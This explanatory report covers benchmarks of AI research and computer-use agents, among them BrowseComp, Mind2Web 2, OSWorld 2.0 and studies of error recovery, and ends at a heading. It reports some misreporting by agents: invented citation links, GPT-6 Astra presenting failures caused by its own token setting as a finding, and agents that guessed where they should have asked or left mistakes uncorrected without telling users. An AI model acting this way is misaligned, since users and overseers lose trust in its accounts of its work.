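OpenAI's BrowseComp, from 2025, tests whether an agent can keep searching until it finds an obscure fact. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) describes its 1,266 questions, which cover subjects such as history, science and entertainment and have short answers that are hard to find but easy to check. To keep the questions difficult, the question writers confirmed, among other things, that ChatGPT and an early version of OpenAI's research agent couldn't answer them. This selection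 guaranteed that those models would do badly at launch, so their scores are weak evidence of how they would handle ordinary questions.

Finding one answer may mean going through hundreds of pages. The grader compares only the final answer with a stored one, so an agent that guesses correctly gets the same mark as one that confirms the fact in two sources. The test doesn't measure whether an agent found all the relevant evidence or cited it properly. *Mind2Web 2* adds that questions with a single fixed answer differ systematically from the questions users ask.

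### People and agents on the same research tasks

The 130 tasks in Mind2Web 2 are closer to everyday research. In one, the searcher must find five pieces of furniture that meet particular requirements and fit a budget. Many answers change over time, as prices and stock do. The searcher must also cite pages that support the answer.

The researchers wrote a grading program for each task, with 34 individual checks on average. Some checks are essential, and failing one gives that part of the answer a score of 0. Otherwise, the score is the average of the remaining parts. For the furniture task, this works out as

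score = acceptable pieces / 5, if the total is within the budget

score = 0, if it is not

Four acceptable pieces would score 0.8 if they fit the budget and 0 if they exceeded it. The partial score averages these results, and the binary score counts only the perfect ones.

Seven people attempted 30 randomly chosen tasks, with three people on each. They could give up after an hour, or earlier if they saw no clear way to finish. On average they spent 18 minutes on a task and opened 110 pages on eight websites. The most demanding task involved opening 375 pages.

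The table compares them with four of the ten AI systems that the researchers tested in 2025. Each system attempted every task three times.

| Searcher | Partial score | Binary score | Tasks with at least one success in three attempts | Average minutes | Average words in answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT Search | 26% | 6% | 11% | under 1 | 314 |
| OpenAI Operator | 26% | 10% | 17% | 9.7 | 160 |
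| Gemini Deep Research | 45% | 18% | 30% | 7.4 | 3,357 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 54% | 28% | 40% | 8.4 | 559 |
| People | 79% | 54% | 83% | 18.4 | 186 |

OpenAI Deep Research, the best of the ten systems, completed about half as many tasks as people in less than half the time. The comparison is approximate because the systems attempted 120 tasks and people attempted only 30 of them.

The people failed 46% of their attempts, but all three failed on only 17% of tasks. Nearly two-thirds of the failed attempts were therefore on tasks that another participant completed. Most of these failures probably came from slips or lost patience. The human score could rise if the participants had more reason to persist.

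OpenAI, Google and the other developers have released much stronger models since these results, and the best OSWorld scores more than doubled between January 2025 and August 2026. A current research system would probably do considerably better than 28%, though we can't tell from success on desktop tasks how much better.

Among the 2025 systems, Operator, which worked through a browser one page at a time, completed far fewer tasks than OpenAI Deep Research, which also had search and coding tools. But live browsing helped when the answer changed often. On 57 tasks that clearly depended on current information, most systems did worse than on the rest, while Operator and the people did about as well or better. An agent that only reads a search engine's results is fast, but it can't get a price that appears only after someone fills in a form.

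Gemini's answers were six times as long as OpenAI Deep Research's, but Gemini completed fewer tasks.

### How long to keep searching

Slower versions of the same product scored higher. Grok DeepSearch averaged 2.6 minutes per Mind2Web 2 task and got a partial score of 40%, while the slower DeeperSearch averaged 5.7 minutes and got 52%. Perplexity's quick and slow products showed a similar difference. The paired products presumably use the same underlying models, but they may differ in other ways, so time alone may not explain the gain. In foraging theory's terms, the faster versions seem to have stopped while there was still a lot to find.

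Xue and colleagues found a related pattern within individual websites using their benchmark Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live sites. The agent starts on the relevant site with instructions not to use Google, so the benchmark measures how well it searches the site's pages, menus and filters.

The researchers built the test because reported success rates for agents had reached nearly 90% on WebVoyager, an older benchmark of live websites. They wrote a simple program that made one Google search and opened one result. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks, so a high score there was weak evidence of thorough browsing. The same program solved 22% of a sample from the new benchmark, and only 3% of the hardest tasks.

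Human graders found that Operator completed 61.3% of the Online-Mind2Web tasks in early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 56.3%, and the other four agents completed 28% to 31%. The researchers compared the number of steps each agent took with the number a human annotator had needed:

E = average of (agent's steps / annotator's steps), over the tasks the agent completed

Operator averaged 2.6 times as many steps per task as the human annotator and spent up to 44 minutes on some difficult tasks. It explored sites extensively, rechecked the requirements and corrected missing filters. The other agents averaged about as many steps as the annotator, but they tended to commit to one approach and get stuck.

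Their apparent efficiency comes partly from the formula, which leaves out failures, so an agent that completes only the easy tasks can have an excellent ratio. Online-Mind2Web also has no human success rate to compare with Operator's 61.3%, because the annotator's steps measure only the length of a successful route.

Agents can take extra steps without searching more carefully. Operator, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the open-source agent Browser Use took nearly twice as many steps on tasks they failed as on tasks they completed, mainly because they repeated actions or ran into pop-up windows. Mistakes with filters and sorting made up 57.7% of Operator's errors. It often missed a date or number in the request, or entered the wrong range. An agent that sets the wrong filter can search for a long time without reaching the right page.

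Newer models didn't always score higher. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (October 2025) reported a best score of 42.3% on Online-Mind2Web, from GPT-5 in a harness called SeeAct. Operator had earlier scored much higher, but OpenAI had trained it specifically for browsing with reinforcement learning, while the leaderboard ran general models in two ready-made harnesses. The harness also affected the cost. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 36.7% in SeeAct for $246 and 40.0% in Browser Use for $1,577.

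Scores from different months are hard to compare because the websites keep changing. When Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from the original Mind2Web benchmark, 47% were no longer valid or had outdated solutions. They promised to replace tasks in the new benchmark as sites changed. This keeps it usable, but two agents tested a year apart may face different tasks.

### Choosing from a list

An agent can have all the information it needs and still choose badly. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* with an artificial shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. The model received one screenshot with every price, rating and label. The prompt told it to examine the whole image, choose a product for a typical person and explain how each option compared.

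The researchers created 500 versions of the page for each of eight product categories, including staplers, toothpaste and washing machines. They shuffled the products, changed prices and ratings slightly, and assigned labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" at random. Because the labels had nothing to do with quality, any tendency of the model to pick or avoid labeled products had to come from the labels themselves.

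They then estimated how much each change affected a product's chances:

new odds = old odds × e^β

β is the strength of the effect. For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" label had a β of 1.06, which would raise a product's chance of selection from 10% to about 24%. A 10% chance is odds of 0.1/0.9 = 0.111. Multiplying these odds by e^1.06, or about 2.89, gives 0.321, which is a chance of 0.321/1.321 = 24%.

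The next table shows how each change would affect a product that starts with a 10% chance. The top-row figures come from applying the same formula to the published estimates.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Add an "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Raise the rating by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
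| Move from the bottom row to the top | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |

Moving a product to the top row increased Claude's likelihood of choosing it more than a better rating did. The row gave no information about the product, while the label and the rating might have indicated something about its quality.

The models also missed small differences that should have determined their choice. When the listings were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 higher, Claude Sonnet 4 chose a lower-rated listing in 28.7% of trials. Errors were much rarer when the ratings differed more.

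Screenshots alone don't explain the effect of position, because it remained when the models received a plain text list instead of the page. Telling them to ignore position did little to reduce it. The preferred position also varied by model, with GPT-4.1 favouring the left column, Claude the two middle columns and Gemini the two on the right. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its preference from the bottom row to the top. These differences between models given the same page suggest that training played a large part in the bias, but the experiment can't show which data or rewards caused it.

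People also favour products near the top of a page and respond to endorsements. Allouah and colleagues did not test people in the same shop, so their results don't show whether the models were more easily swayed than people. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may have different preferences. The change in Gemini shows that an update can change a model's preferences without warning to shoppers or sellers.

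Sellers could take advantage of these habits. The researchers gave an AI model one product's details and its competitors' sales, then had it rewrite the product's description without inventing features. This significantly increased the product's share of purchases in a quarter of the combinations of product and shopping model. One mousepad gained 21.8 percentage points with GPT-4.1. If research agents choose web pages in a similar way, publishers could make weak sources more attractive to them by changing only the wording. That risk is plausible, but the experiment covered only shopping.

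### Whether the sources support the answer

A citation is useful only if the link works and the page supports the claim. The researchers behind *Mind2Web 2* had people examine answers from five AI systems and from the human participants, and they found several ways in which citations went wrong:

- The answer made a claim and gave no source.
- The link had expired, or the model had invented it. In one task, an open-source agent from Hugging Face produced an Amazon link without visiting Amazon.
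- The page existed but had nothing to do with the claim.
- The page was relevant, but the answer misreported what was on it.

These errors happen at different points in the search, so they need different remedies. A harness could catch an invented link by comparing it with the addresses the agent had opened. That check would not catch a wrong price copied from the right page, so a person or another model would have to reread the page.

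Operator visited real pages, as people do, but it often gave invalid links and left out citations that the instructions required. The researchers point out that developers usually train web agents to navigate sites or find answers without giving sources. This explanation is plausible, because an agent that has learned only to reach the right page has had little practice recording where each fact came from. But the researchers did not test it by training an agent with and without citations.

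People made these mistakes too, sometimes misreporting a source when they had a lot of material to deal with. Checking citations was also hard. A human evaluator and the grading software each made 720 judgments about 30 answers and disagreed on 35. A review found that the person was wrong in 27 of these cases and the software in 7. Even a well-informed reader who checks every citation may therefore miss some errors. The review covered only the disagreements, so it could not reveal errors that the person and the software both made.

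In one remaining disagreement, an answer cited two sources, one giving the year as 2016 and the other as 2017. The grader required only one source to support the claim, so it accepted 2016. An agent can therefore get full marks for its citations without resolving a contradiction between them. A careful researcher would try to find out which source was right, or at least mention the conflict.

### Where agents search better than people

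Long searches are tedious, and by mid-2025 some agents were better than people at keeping track of every requirement. In Mind2Web 2, the most common human error was giving an answer that broke one of the task's conditions or contained an obvious factual mistake. One participant, for example, listed Canada's University of Waterloo as an American institution. OpenAI Deep Research made fewer such errors than the participants did.

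One task was to find news articles that met several subtle conditions. All the human participants failed because they overlooked a detail or misread part of the request. Most of the AI systems interpreted the conditions correctly and did better.

Agents that fetch pages in parallel also have an advantage when evidence is spread over many sites. A person who has to open 110 pages may start skimming or give up, but software can fetch the hundredth page as easily as the first. This advantage is smaller for an agent that works only through the screen, as Operator's results show, and it disappears if the model can't use everything it has collected.

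### Judging what the evidence means

Research requires judging what the evidence means as well as finding sources. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work. The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

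A model that scored 65% may have met the easier requirements and missed the ones that mattered most, so the score doesn't mean it could do 65% of the job. For instance, the models proposed promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In general, they did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended tasks that called for judgment. Hong and colleagues note that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if a person had submitted it.

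Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the standard for employees, not even the two that ranked highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

Epoch's tasks include graphics and data analysis as well as research, so the scores don't measure search ability alone. But one mistake in the October test shows how a model can misjudge evidence it already has. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do, even though its own setting had caused them.

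## Adapting to the user, the page and changes during a task

A research question usually contains most of what the searcher needs to know before starting. Requests at work are often much shorter, because the person receiving them already knows where the files are, how the office does things and whom to ask when something looks wrong. An agent given the same short request has to find all this out, and the request may change before the agent finishes.

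### What one sentence leaves out

OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark that XLANG Lab published with Snorkel AI and other partners in June 2026, includes a task that begins with the request "Please help me submit a reimbursement claim in the ExpenseFlow system." An employee who had claimed expenses before would know the company's account codes, remember the trip and have a rough idea of what it cost. The agent has to find the account codes in a PDF guide, the receipts and tickets in Gmail, and the charges in a bank account. The employee's personal details appear only in an earlier claim.

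To complete the claim, the agent has to find the documents, choose the one correct amount from a receipt that shows several, and account for a new email that changes a figure while it is working. It also has to stop and ask the user about an inconsistency in the evidence that only they can clear up.

An employee might also forget a receipt or copy the wrong amount. But they would probably see the email notification appear. They could also tell from memory that a hotel bill was too high, which the agent can't do because it has no memory of the trip.

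### 108 long workflows

OSWorld 2.0 contains 108 tasks like this one. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original OSWorld. Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per task when limited to one call at a time. Each task involves 2.44 applications or services on average, counting the programs that agents chose to use.

The email, banking and chat sites are copies, 31 in all, that run on the benchmark's own servers. This keeps the main sites from changing between tests and lets the researchers send the agent a message at a chosen point in a task.

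A small group of trained annotators wrote about 90% of the tasks. They learned each field from tutorials, documentation and experimenting with the software, and took ideas from Reddit discussions and their own work. The test therefore covers workplace rules that someone could write down or reconstruct, and is less likely to include habits that a team picks up over years and never records.

Two other annotators then completed each task from start to finish, and the researchers revised or removed any that remained ambiguous or impossible. People could therefore do every task in the final set, though an office worker who had never used computer-aided design (CAD) software would probably fail some.

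The researchers labelled each task with the difficulties it contains. Most tasks have more than one, so the counts overlap.

| Difficulty | Tasks | What the agent has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-source reasoning | 46 | Combine facts from several places, such as a receipt and a bank statement |
| Visual-spatial precision | 45 | Get shapes or layouts exactly right, as in an engineering model |
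| Implicit-state inference | 43 | Find something the request doesn't mention, such as an ID number in an old form |
| Multi-item state tracking | 43 | Keep track of many items, such as a list of purchase requests |
| Conflict disambiguation | 39 | Choose between sources that disagree |
| Multimodal editing | 30 | Edit images, video, audio or 3D models |
| Tutorial following | 22 | Follow a written or video guide |
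| Dynamic environment | 10 | Notice new messages that change the task |
| Streaming interaction | 6 | Act on a screen that keeps moving |
| Proactive interaction | 6 | Ask the user about missing or doubtful information |

Dynamic environments and streaming interaction both involve change, but they require different abilities. In a dynamic environment, a new email can change the right answer, but the agent can still respond correctly if it reads the email a minute late. In a streaming task, the goal stays the same while the target moves. In one hotel booking, a pop-up drifts across the page, and the agent clicks where its close button used to be. The agents in Chen and Wang's tests missed a drifting balloon in much the same way. According to Snorkel AI's account of her talk, Mengqi Yuan, the benchmark's lead author, compared the way such agents work to a person "closing their eyes to think,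 then opening them to act".

Yuan also described a conflict between a page's appearance and its code that a person might never notice. The user wants two adjacent concert seats. Two free seats look adjacent in the picture of the seating plan, but their ID numbers in the code show that they aren't. An agent that works from screenshots and one that reads the code would reach different conclusions, and an agent with both has to decide which to trust.

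### How the grading works

The grader inspects the computer's final state against an average of 27 checkpoints per task, each weighted by importance and difficulty. For one task,

partial score = weight of the checkpoints met / weight of all checkpoints

The weights don't affect the binary score, which requires the agent to meet every checkpoint. Suppose the checkpoints in an expense claim are worth 20 points in total and the employee's ID number is worth one. A claim that is correct except for the ID gets a partial score of 95% and a binary score of 0. The partial score reasonably measures how much work the agent did, but the finance department would probably still send the claim back.

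Programs do most of the checking. Language models judge matters such as whether an email suits its context, and these judgments account for 11.53% of the total score.

When the agent asks a question, a language model plays the user and answers only from a fixed set of facts about the task. In the original OSWorld, agents were told not to ask anything and to do their best with what they had. The simulated user lets researchers test whether an agent asks at the right moment, although a real user may be in a meeting or may not know the answer.

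Different tests can use different models to simulate the user. XLANG Lab used Claude Sonnet 4.6, while *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which describes an agent that combines screen control with typed commands, used Qwen3.7-plus as both the agent and the simulated user. The two models may answer questions differently, which could affect scores on tasks where the agent has to ask one.

### Scores from June to November 2026

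At launch, the best result was 20.6% binary and 54.8% partial, from Claude Opus 4.8. The table shows how the reported scores have changed. Steel.dev records who ran many of these tests and under what conditions.

| System | Binary | Partial | Who reported it | Version of the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | XLANG Lab, June | June release |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI | Release not stated |
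| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI | Release not stated |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta | August release |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic | August release, with changed tasks and grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not given | 72.6% | OpenAI, September | August release, offline tasks only |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | Snorkel AI's leaderboard | Release not stated |
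| Claude Fable 5.2 | Not given | 89.3% | Anthropic, November | OSWorld 2.1, offline tasks only |

Claude Opus 5 appears twice because Snorkel AI lists two results for it at the same effort setting without explaining why they differ. Steel.dev identifies the lower one as Snorkel AI's own run. The 13-point gap between the binary scores is larger than many gaps between competing models. Muse Spark 1.3 also has two scores, 39.3% on the leaderboard and 32.0% in Meta's own report. The progress since June is large by either figure, but the order of the leading models is uncertain.

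The figures for Claude Fable 5.1 conflict too. Its binary score is above 45% in Snorkel AI's account of Yuan's talk, but Steel.dev reports Anthropic's figure as 41.7%. Anthropic's safeguards also stopped the model on some tasks, which then scored zero, so part of its shortfall is unrelated to its ability to use a computer.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the newest scores, all partial and all on OSWorld 2.1: 89.3% for Fable 5.2, 87.2% for Claude Opus 5.5, 81.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had reported 72.6% for Astra on the older August release, about seven points lower, which suggests that some of the rise to 89.3% comes from changes in the test or its settings.

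An agent with a partial score of 89.3% could have finished most of its tasks or none of them. It would finish none if it missed about three of the 27 checkpoints on every task, and most if its losses were concentrated in a few difficult tasks. Neither extreme is likely, but only the binary score measures how many tasks the agent finished.

The two scores can even move in opposite directions for a single model. In the higher-scoring set of Claude Opus 5 results on Snorkel AI's leaderboard, the model scored 36.9% binary and 68.9% partial at the "high" effort setting. At the next setting up, its partial score rose to 73.1% while its binary score fell to 33.3%. The fall is about four tasks, so chance could explain it, but extra effort doesn't guarantee more finished work.

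### How small errors could add up

A long task gives an agent more chances to go wrong. Suppose every tool call has the same probability p of being right, mistakes are independent of each other, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing a task with n calls is then

P = pⁿ

With 99.5% reliability per call and 318 calls,

P = 0.995³¹⁸ ≈ 0.20

An agent that was wrong once in 200 calls would complete about 20% of such tasks. Halving the error rate to one in 400 would raise the figure to about 45%. A small improvement in each step could therefore greatly increase the share of tasks an agent finishes.

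The result of 20% is close to the best launch score of 20.6% only by coincidence. The 318 calls come from Claude Opus 4.7 making one call at a time, a setup in which it completed 13.9% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 20.6% with an average of 482 calls, for which the same formula and reliability would predict 9%.

Using the formula to calculate reliability per call from the launch results shows another problem. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of the tasks with an average of 150 calls, which implies a reliability of 98.6% per call. MiniMax M3 completed 4.6% with an average of 327 calls, which implies 99.1%. By this measure MiniMax M3 is more reliable, although GPT-5.5 completed nearly three times as many tasks. A call can be anything from a short wait to a script that does the work of dozens of clicks, so reliability per call doesn't mean the same thing for each model.

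The assumptions also fail in ordinary work. An agent can notice a wrong entry and correct it. Mistakes are often linked. For example, an agent that misreads the company's expense rules may apply the same wrong code to every receipt. An agent can also make every click correctly and still fail because it never asked a necessary question. The formula illustrates why long tasks are hard, but it can't measure how reliable an agent is.

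### Long tasks and easy ones

The launch models completed a smaller share of the tasks that take people longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in XLANG Lab's comparison finished more than 10% of tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none finished any that take longer.

Newer agents must have exceeded this limit. Only about 30% of the tasks take a person an hour or less, so an agent that completes 44% must be finishing some that take longer.

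A task's length explains only part of its difficulty for agents. XLANG Lab called a task easy for people if a skilled person could finish it in less than 30 minutes. It called a task easy for agents if five launch models had an average partial score above 70%, and hard for agents if the average was below 30%. Of the tasks that were easy for people, 11% were also easy for agents and 44% were hard for them. These percentages imply that only nine tasks were easy for people, of which one was easy for agents and four were hard.

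The percentages are imprecise because there are so few tasks, but the examples help explain the gap. A person can close a moving pop-up or watch an edited video to check that it looks right, while an agent that receives occasional still images has trouble with both. The researchers contrast this with studies of software engineering, where human completion time better predicts an agent's success. Programming mostly involves text, which doesn't change while the agent reads it.

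### Missing a change or failing to ask

When an agent scores low on tasks with new messages, the messages may not have caused the failures. The agent may have gone wrong earlier, or found a shortcut that avoided the difficulty. XLANG Lab therefore sorted attempts by Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and MiniMax M3 into three groups. In "handled" attempts, the agent dealt with the difficulty. In "blocked" attempts, the difficulty caused the failure. The rest were "untested".

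The researchers conclude that agents are weakest when they have to find information missing from the instruction and keep it up to date, which includes handling hidden facts, long lists of items, conflicting sources and changing tasks. The raw scores show a smaller weakness for changing tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had partial scores of 45% to 46% on the ten tasks of this kind, compared with about 49% on the whole benchmark.

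One of the tasks that change partway through involves a spreadsheet of purchase orders. While the agent is reading one request in the team chat, a new message overrides an earlier rule, and a later correction changes the budget and the permitted suppliers. Claude Opus 4.7 preserved the spreadsheet's structure but missed a colleague's approval for a Salesforce purchase. A person with the chat window open might also miss the approval, but they would be more likely to see it arrive, because the agent has to decide to reread the chat.

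Agents also tended to guess when they should have asked. In another task, the agent must fill out a DS-2019 application, which is part of getting a J-1 student visa for the United States. Evidence about the student's finances is missing, and only the user can supply it. Weaker agents submitted the application without it instead of asking.

Claude Opus 4.7 had a partial score of 52.0% on the tasks that require the agent to ask a question, and GPT-5.5 had 43.1%. XLANG Lab takes this as a sign that the Claude model was better at judging when to ask. There were only six of these tasks, so a single result can move a model's average by many points, and the gap is weak evidence of a general difference.

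Agents may guess rather than ask partly because of earlier tests and training tasks. The original OSWorld rewarded agents for doing their best without asking, and agents trained on similar tasks would have had little practice in asking. XLANG Lab did not test this explanation by training agents with and without a user they could question.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes newer behaviour that addresses both problems. The model reportedly fills in routine gaps from context and asks a question when the answer could change the result. In the Codex software, it can continue with other parts of the job while it waits. If the user doesn't reply, it makes sensible assumptions about minor points but holds off on important decisions. This is close to how a good assistant would treat a busy manager, although OpenAI gives examples of the behaviour and no separate score.

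OpenAI also acknowledges that earlier models sometimes treated a message sent during a task as an entirely new goal and dropped the original request. For example, a user who added "use the March figures" might have got a table of March figures without the report they had asked for. OpenAI reports that Astra adds the new requirement to the old ones. An agent that checks for messages more often also needs this ability, or each message could make it drop earlier instructions.

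### Learning a person's files and habits

Each OSWorld 2.0 task includes a user with a history. Names, dates, amounts and past messages agree across the files and websites, except where the researchers deliberately added a conflict, so an agent can work out a missing fact by looking through old correspondence, as a new assistant might.

MyPCBench, which Lawrence Jang and colleagues published in 2026, concentrates on such personal information. Its tasks take place on a computer set up as one person's own. According to XLANG Lab, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averages 45.8 steps per task on MyPCBench, compared with 253.3 on OSWorld 2.0. The shorter tasks make MyPCBench better for finding failures to use personal details, since an agent in OSWorld 2.0 might find the right detail and then lose it 200 steps later.

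An employee learns from one expense claim how to file the next. OSWorld 2.0 doesn't test this kind of learning, because each task starts from its own prepared workspace. Its scores measure how well an agent does each task without experience from earlier ones. An agent that kept notes about its user between tasks might do better in practice than in the benchmark, as long as the notes stayed accurate when the user's job or preferences changed.

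### Learning unfamiliar software

Agents in OSWorld 2.0 also have to learn programs that a regular user would already know. XLANG Lab classified short stretches of the launch models' attempts by what the models were doing. The models spent 13.8% of their activity working out what the tools did, more than the 10.1% they spent carrying out the task.

Written guides don't always solve the problem. For the benchmark, the researchers started with popular tutorials and discarded those whose tasks an agent could complete from background knowledge or with a script instead of following the guide. The remaining tutorials are useful for testing whether an agent can learn from instructions, but this selection makes them harder for agents than typical tutorials. Videos are especially difficult, and Yuan said even leading agents had trouble with those longer than about half an hour.

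Knowing what each control does may not be enough to use a specialised program. In one task, agents had to rebuild a support bracket in the CAD program FreeCAD from an engineering drawing. They read the dimensions and produced something that looked like a bracket but had the wrong geometry. An engineer would know which measurements depend on each other and check them. An agent without this knowledge can follow the menus correctly and still not notice that the part won't fit.

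Without instructions, a person can try things and see what happens. ARC-AGI-3 tests this with game-like environments whose rules the player has to discover. OpenAI reported scores of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra needed fewer actions than the benchmark's human baseline on 96% of the levels. OpenAI used its own harness with two changed settings, which may have helped, but the increase is too large to dismiss.

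This ability to explore doesn't extend to all software. Astra almost always failed Lu and colleagues' dragging task with an unfamiliar mouse setting, although one test movement would have revealed how the setting worked. It can evidently learn new rules by trial and error, but it doesn't always detect when a familiar action, such as dragging, has to be relearned.

### Longer attempts and better memory

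Giving an agent more steps helps only up to a point. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 4.6% of the tasks with a limit of 150 steps, 13.0% with 300 and 13.9% with 500. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% at all three limits. Both models evidently stopped or got stuck on most of the remaining tasks for reasons other than the step limit.

Sending several actions at once raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 13.9% to 18.2%, a larger gain than the last 200 steps gave, though its partial score stayed at about 49%. With this method, the agent waits for the model less often, which also gives the screen fewer chances to change.

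Memory also limited the launch models. Yuan explained that an agent might read a number near the start of a task and get it wrong 300 steps later, and so could fail a simple checkpoint after passing a difficult one. People forget numbers too, but they usually remember which email to reopen to find them.

Developers have tried to give agents something similar. When a long session fills the model's context, harnesses often replace the older part with a summary, and each summary can leave out a detail that matters later. In Codex, GPT-6 Astra can instead keep notes and search the earlier text for anything they omit. In September 2026 this setting was still experimental, and OpenAI described it mainly for programming. The setting would help with the expense claim only if the harness had saved the amount as text.

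Models have also become better at using a long context directly. On OpenAI's test of finding particular items in texts of roughly 500,000 to a million tokens, Astra scored 96.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8%. On the offline OSWorld 2.0 tasks, Astra's partial score was about seven points higher than Sol's, and OpenAI estimated that Astra took about 40 minutes per task and Sol about 75. The two models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from better use of long context.

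## Checking work, correcting mistakes and knowing when to stop

An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls in one task will almost certainly get some of them wrong. People constantly make mistakes too. In both cases, the result depends on what the agent or person does next.

### Four steps in correcting a mistake

Someone who types a hotel bill into the flights box of an expense claim has to notice that something is wrong, find the cause, fix it and check that the fix worked. An agent has to go through the same four steps, and its control loop can fail at each one.

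| Step | In the expense claim | How an agent can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | The flight total looks too high | The harness reports that the typing succeeded, and the model moves on without checking where the text went |
| Find the cause | The hotel bill is in the flight box | The harness has discarded the screenshot that showed the slip |
| Undo or repair | Clear the box and enter the bill in the right one | The model enters the bill again and leaves the first copy in place |
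| Confirm | Reopen the saved claim and check both amounts | The model takes a "Saved" message as proof |

### Noticing the mistake

Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, measured how often agents notice the kinds of mistakes they actually make. They collected failed attempts at OSWorld tasks, found the action where each one went wrong, and had another agent take over shortly afterwards with the history so far. For each of the 1,216 resulting test cases, an AI judge decided whether the new agent had recognised the mistake straight away.

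GPT-5.1 recognised the mistake in 33.9% of cases and Qwen3-VL-Plus in 65.4%. Mistakes also became harder to fix with time. Qwen3-VL-Plus finished 46.1% of the tasks when it took over one step after the mistake, and 33.5% when it took over five steps after. The researchers work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, and newer models have since overtaken both of those tested.

An agent can notice a mistake and still lack the skill to fix it. When the researchers paired GPT-5.1 with a separate model that chose where to click, GPT-5.1 noticed about as many mistakes as before (34.6%), but its success one step after the mistake rose from 16.5% to 44.2%. Some of what looks like poor self-correction is therefore difficulty clicking in the right place.

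Errors in planning, or in judging how much of the task was done, were much harder to recover from than wrong clicks. Bu and colleagues found that existing training data contained few such errors and mostly showed mistakes that were typical of people or immediately obvious.

To test whether this mattered, they trained a small model on 100,000 examples, including 10,000 of error correction. Replacing people's corrections with agents' corrections of their own errors raised the share of mistakes the model detected from 17.2% to 26.6%, and its OSWorld score from 16.1% to 18.8%. The other 90,000 examples stayed the same, so this is good evidence that training data affects self-correction, at least in a small model.

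### Finding the cause and repairing it

*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) separated the later steps by giving agents different amounts of help. It restored 129 situations in which an AI agent had just made a mistake, such as switching on roaming for the wrong phone line, and had 12 models carry on from there. These agents act through software calls and have no screen, so they can't have failed by misreading screenshots or missing clicks.

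The table shows the share of mistakes that the models corrected. GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of them, faced 75 of the 129 situations.

| Help given | All 12 models | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2% | 21% |
| A notice that an earlier action was wrong | 2% | 21% |
| Which action was wrong | 2% | 27% |
| A description of the error and a repair plan | 11% | 43% |

Pointing out the wrong action to most models made almost no difference. They either failed to identify what was wrong with it or couldn't find a fix.

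A full recovery also required the agent to finish the task and tell the user, if there was one, about the mistake. GPT-6.1 Sol recovered fully in 16% of runs without help and 27% with a plan. These figures understate its ability, because 15 of the 129 mistakes provably had no fix and the researchers found none for another 57. With a plan, it recovered fully in 13 of the 18 customer-service situations that had a known fix.

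An ordinary success score can miss mistakes that an agent leaves uncorrected. In one group of tasks, 40 of the 84 successful runs left the original mistake, such as a duplicate payment, in place. Most models also seldom told the simulated customer about the mistake. Without a plan, GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 74% of its runs, and no other model did so in more than 6%.

In computer use, the simplest way to fix a mistake is often to return to the state before it. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) took successful attempts and pushed the agent off course partway through. It counted a recovery only if the screen matched the one from before the disruption and replaying the rest of the original actions completed the task.

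Agents that simply carried on, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, rarely went back. Telling them to restore the earlier state and showing them what it looked like raised the recovery rate by about 18 percentage points on average. The models evidently can sometimes retrace their steps but seldom do so unprompted.

The gain was smaller for open models with extensive training in computer use. Bang and colleagues suggest that training on recordings in which every step moves the task forward may weaken a model's ability to go back. The models differ in other ways too, so this remains a hypothesis.

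The test is also strict, since many mistakes don't require going back. Someone who saves a file under the wrong name can rename it. On complete OSWorld tasks, adding a recovery procedure raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate from 70.3% to 71.8%, a gain no larger than the variation between runs.

### Checking often and checking the right thing

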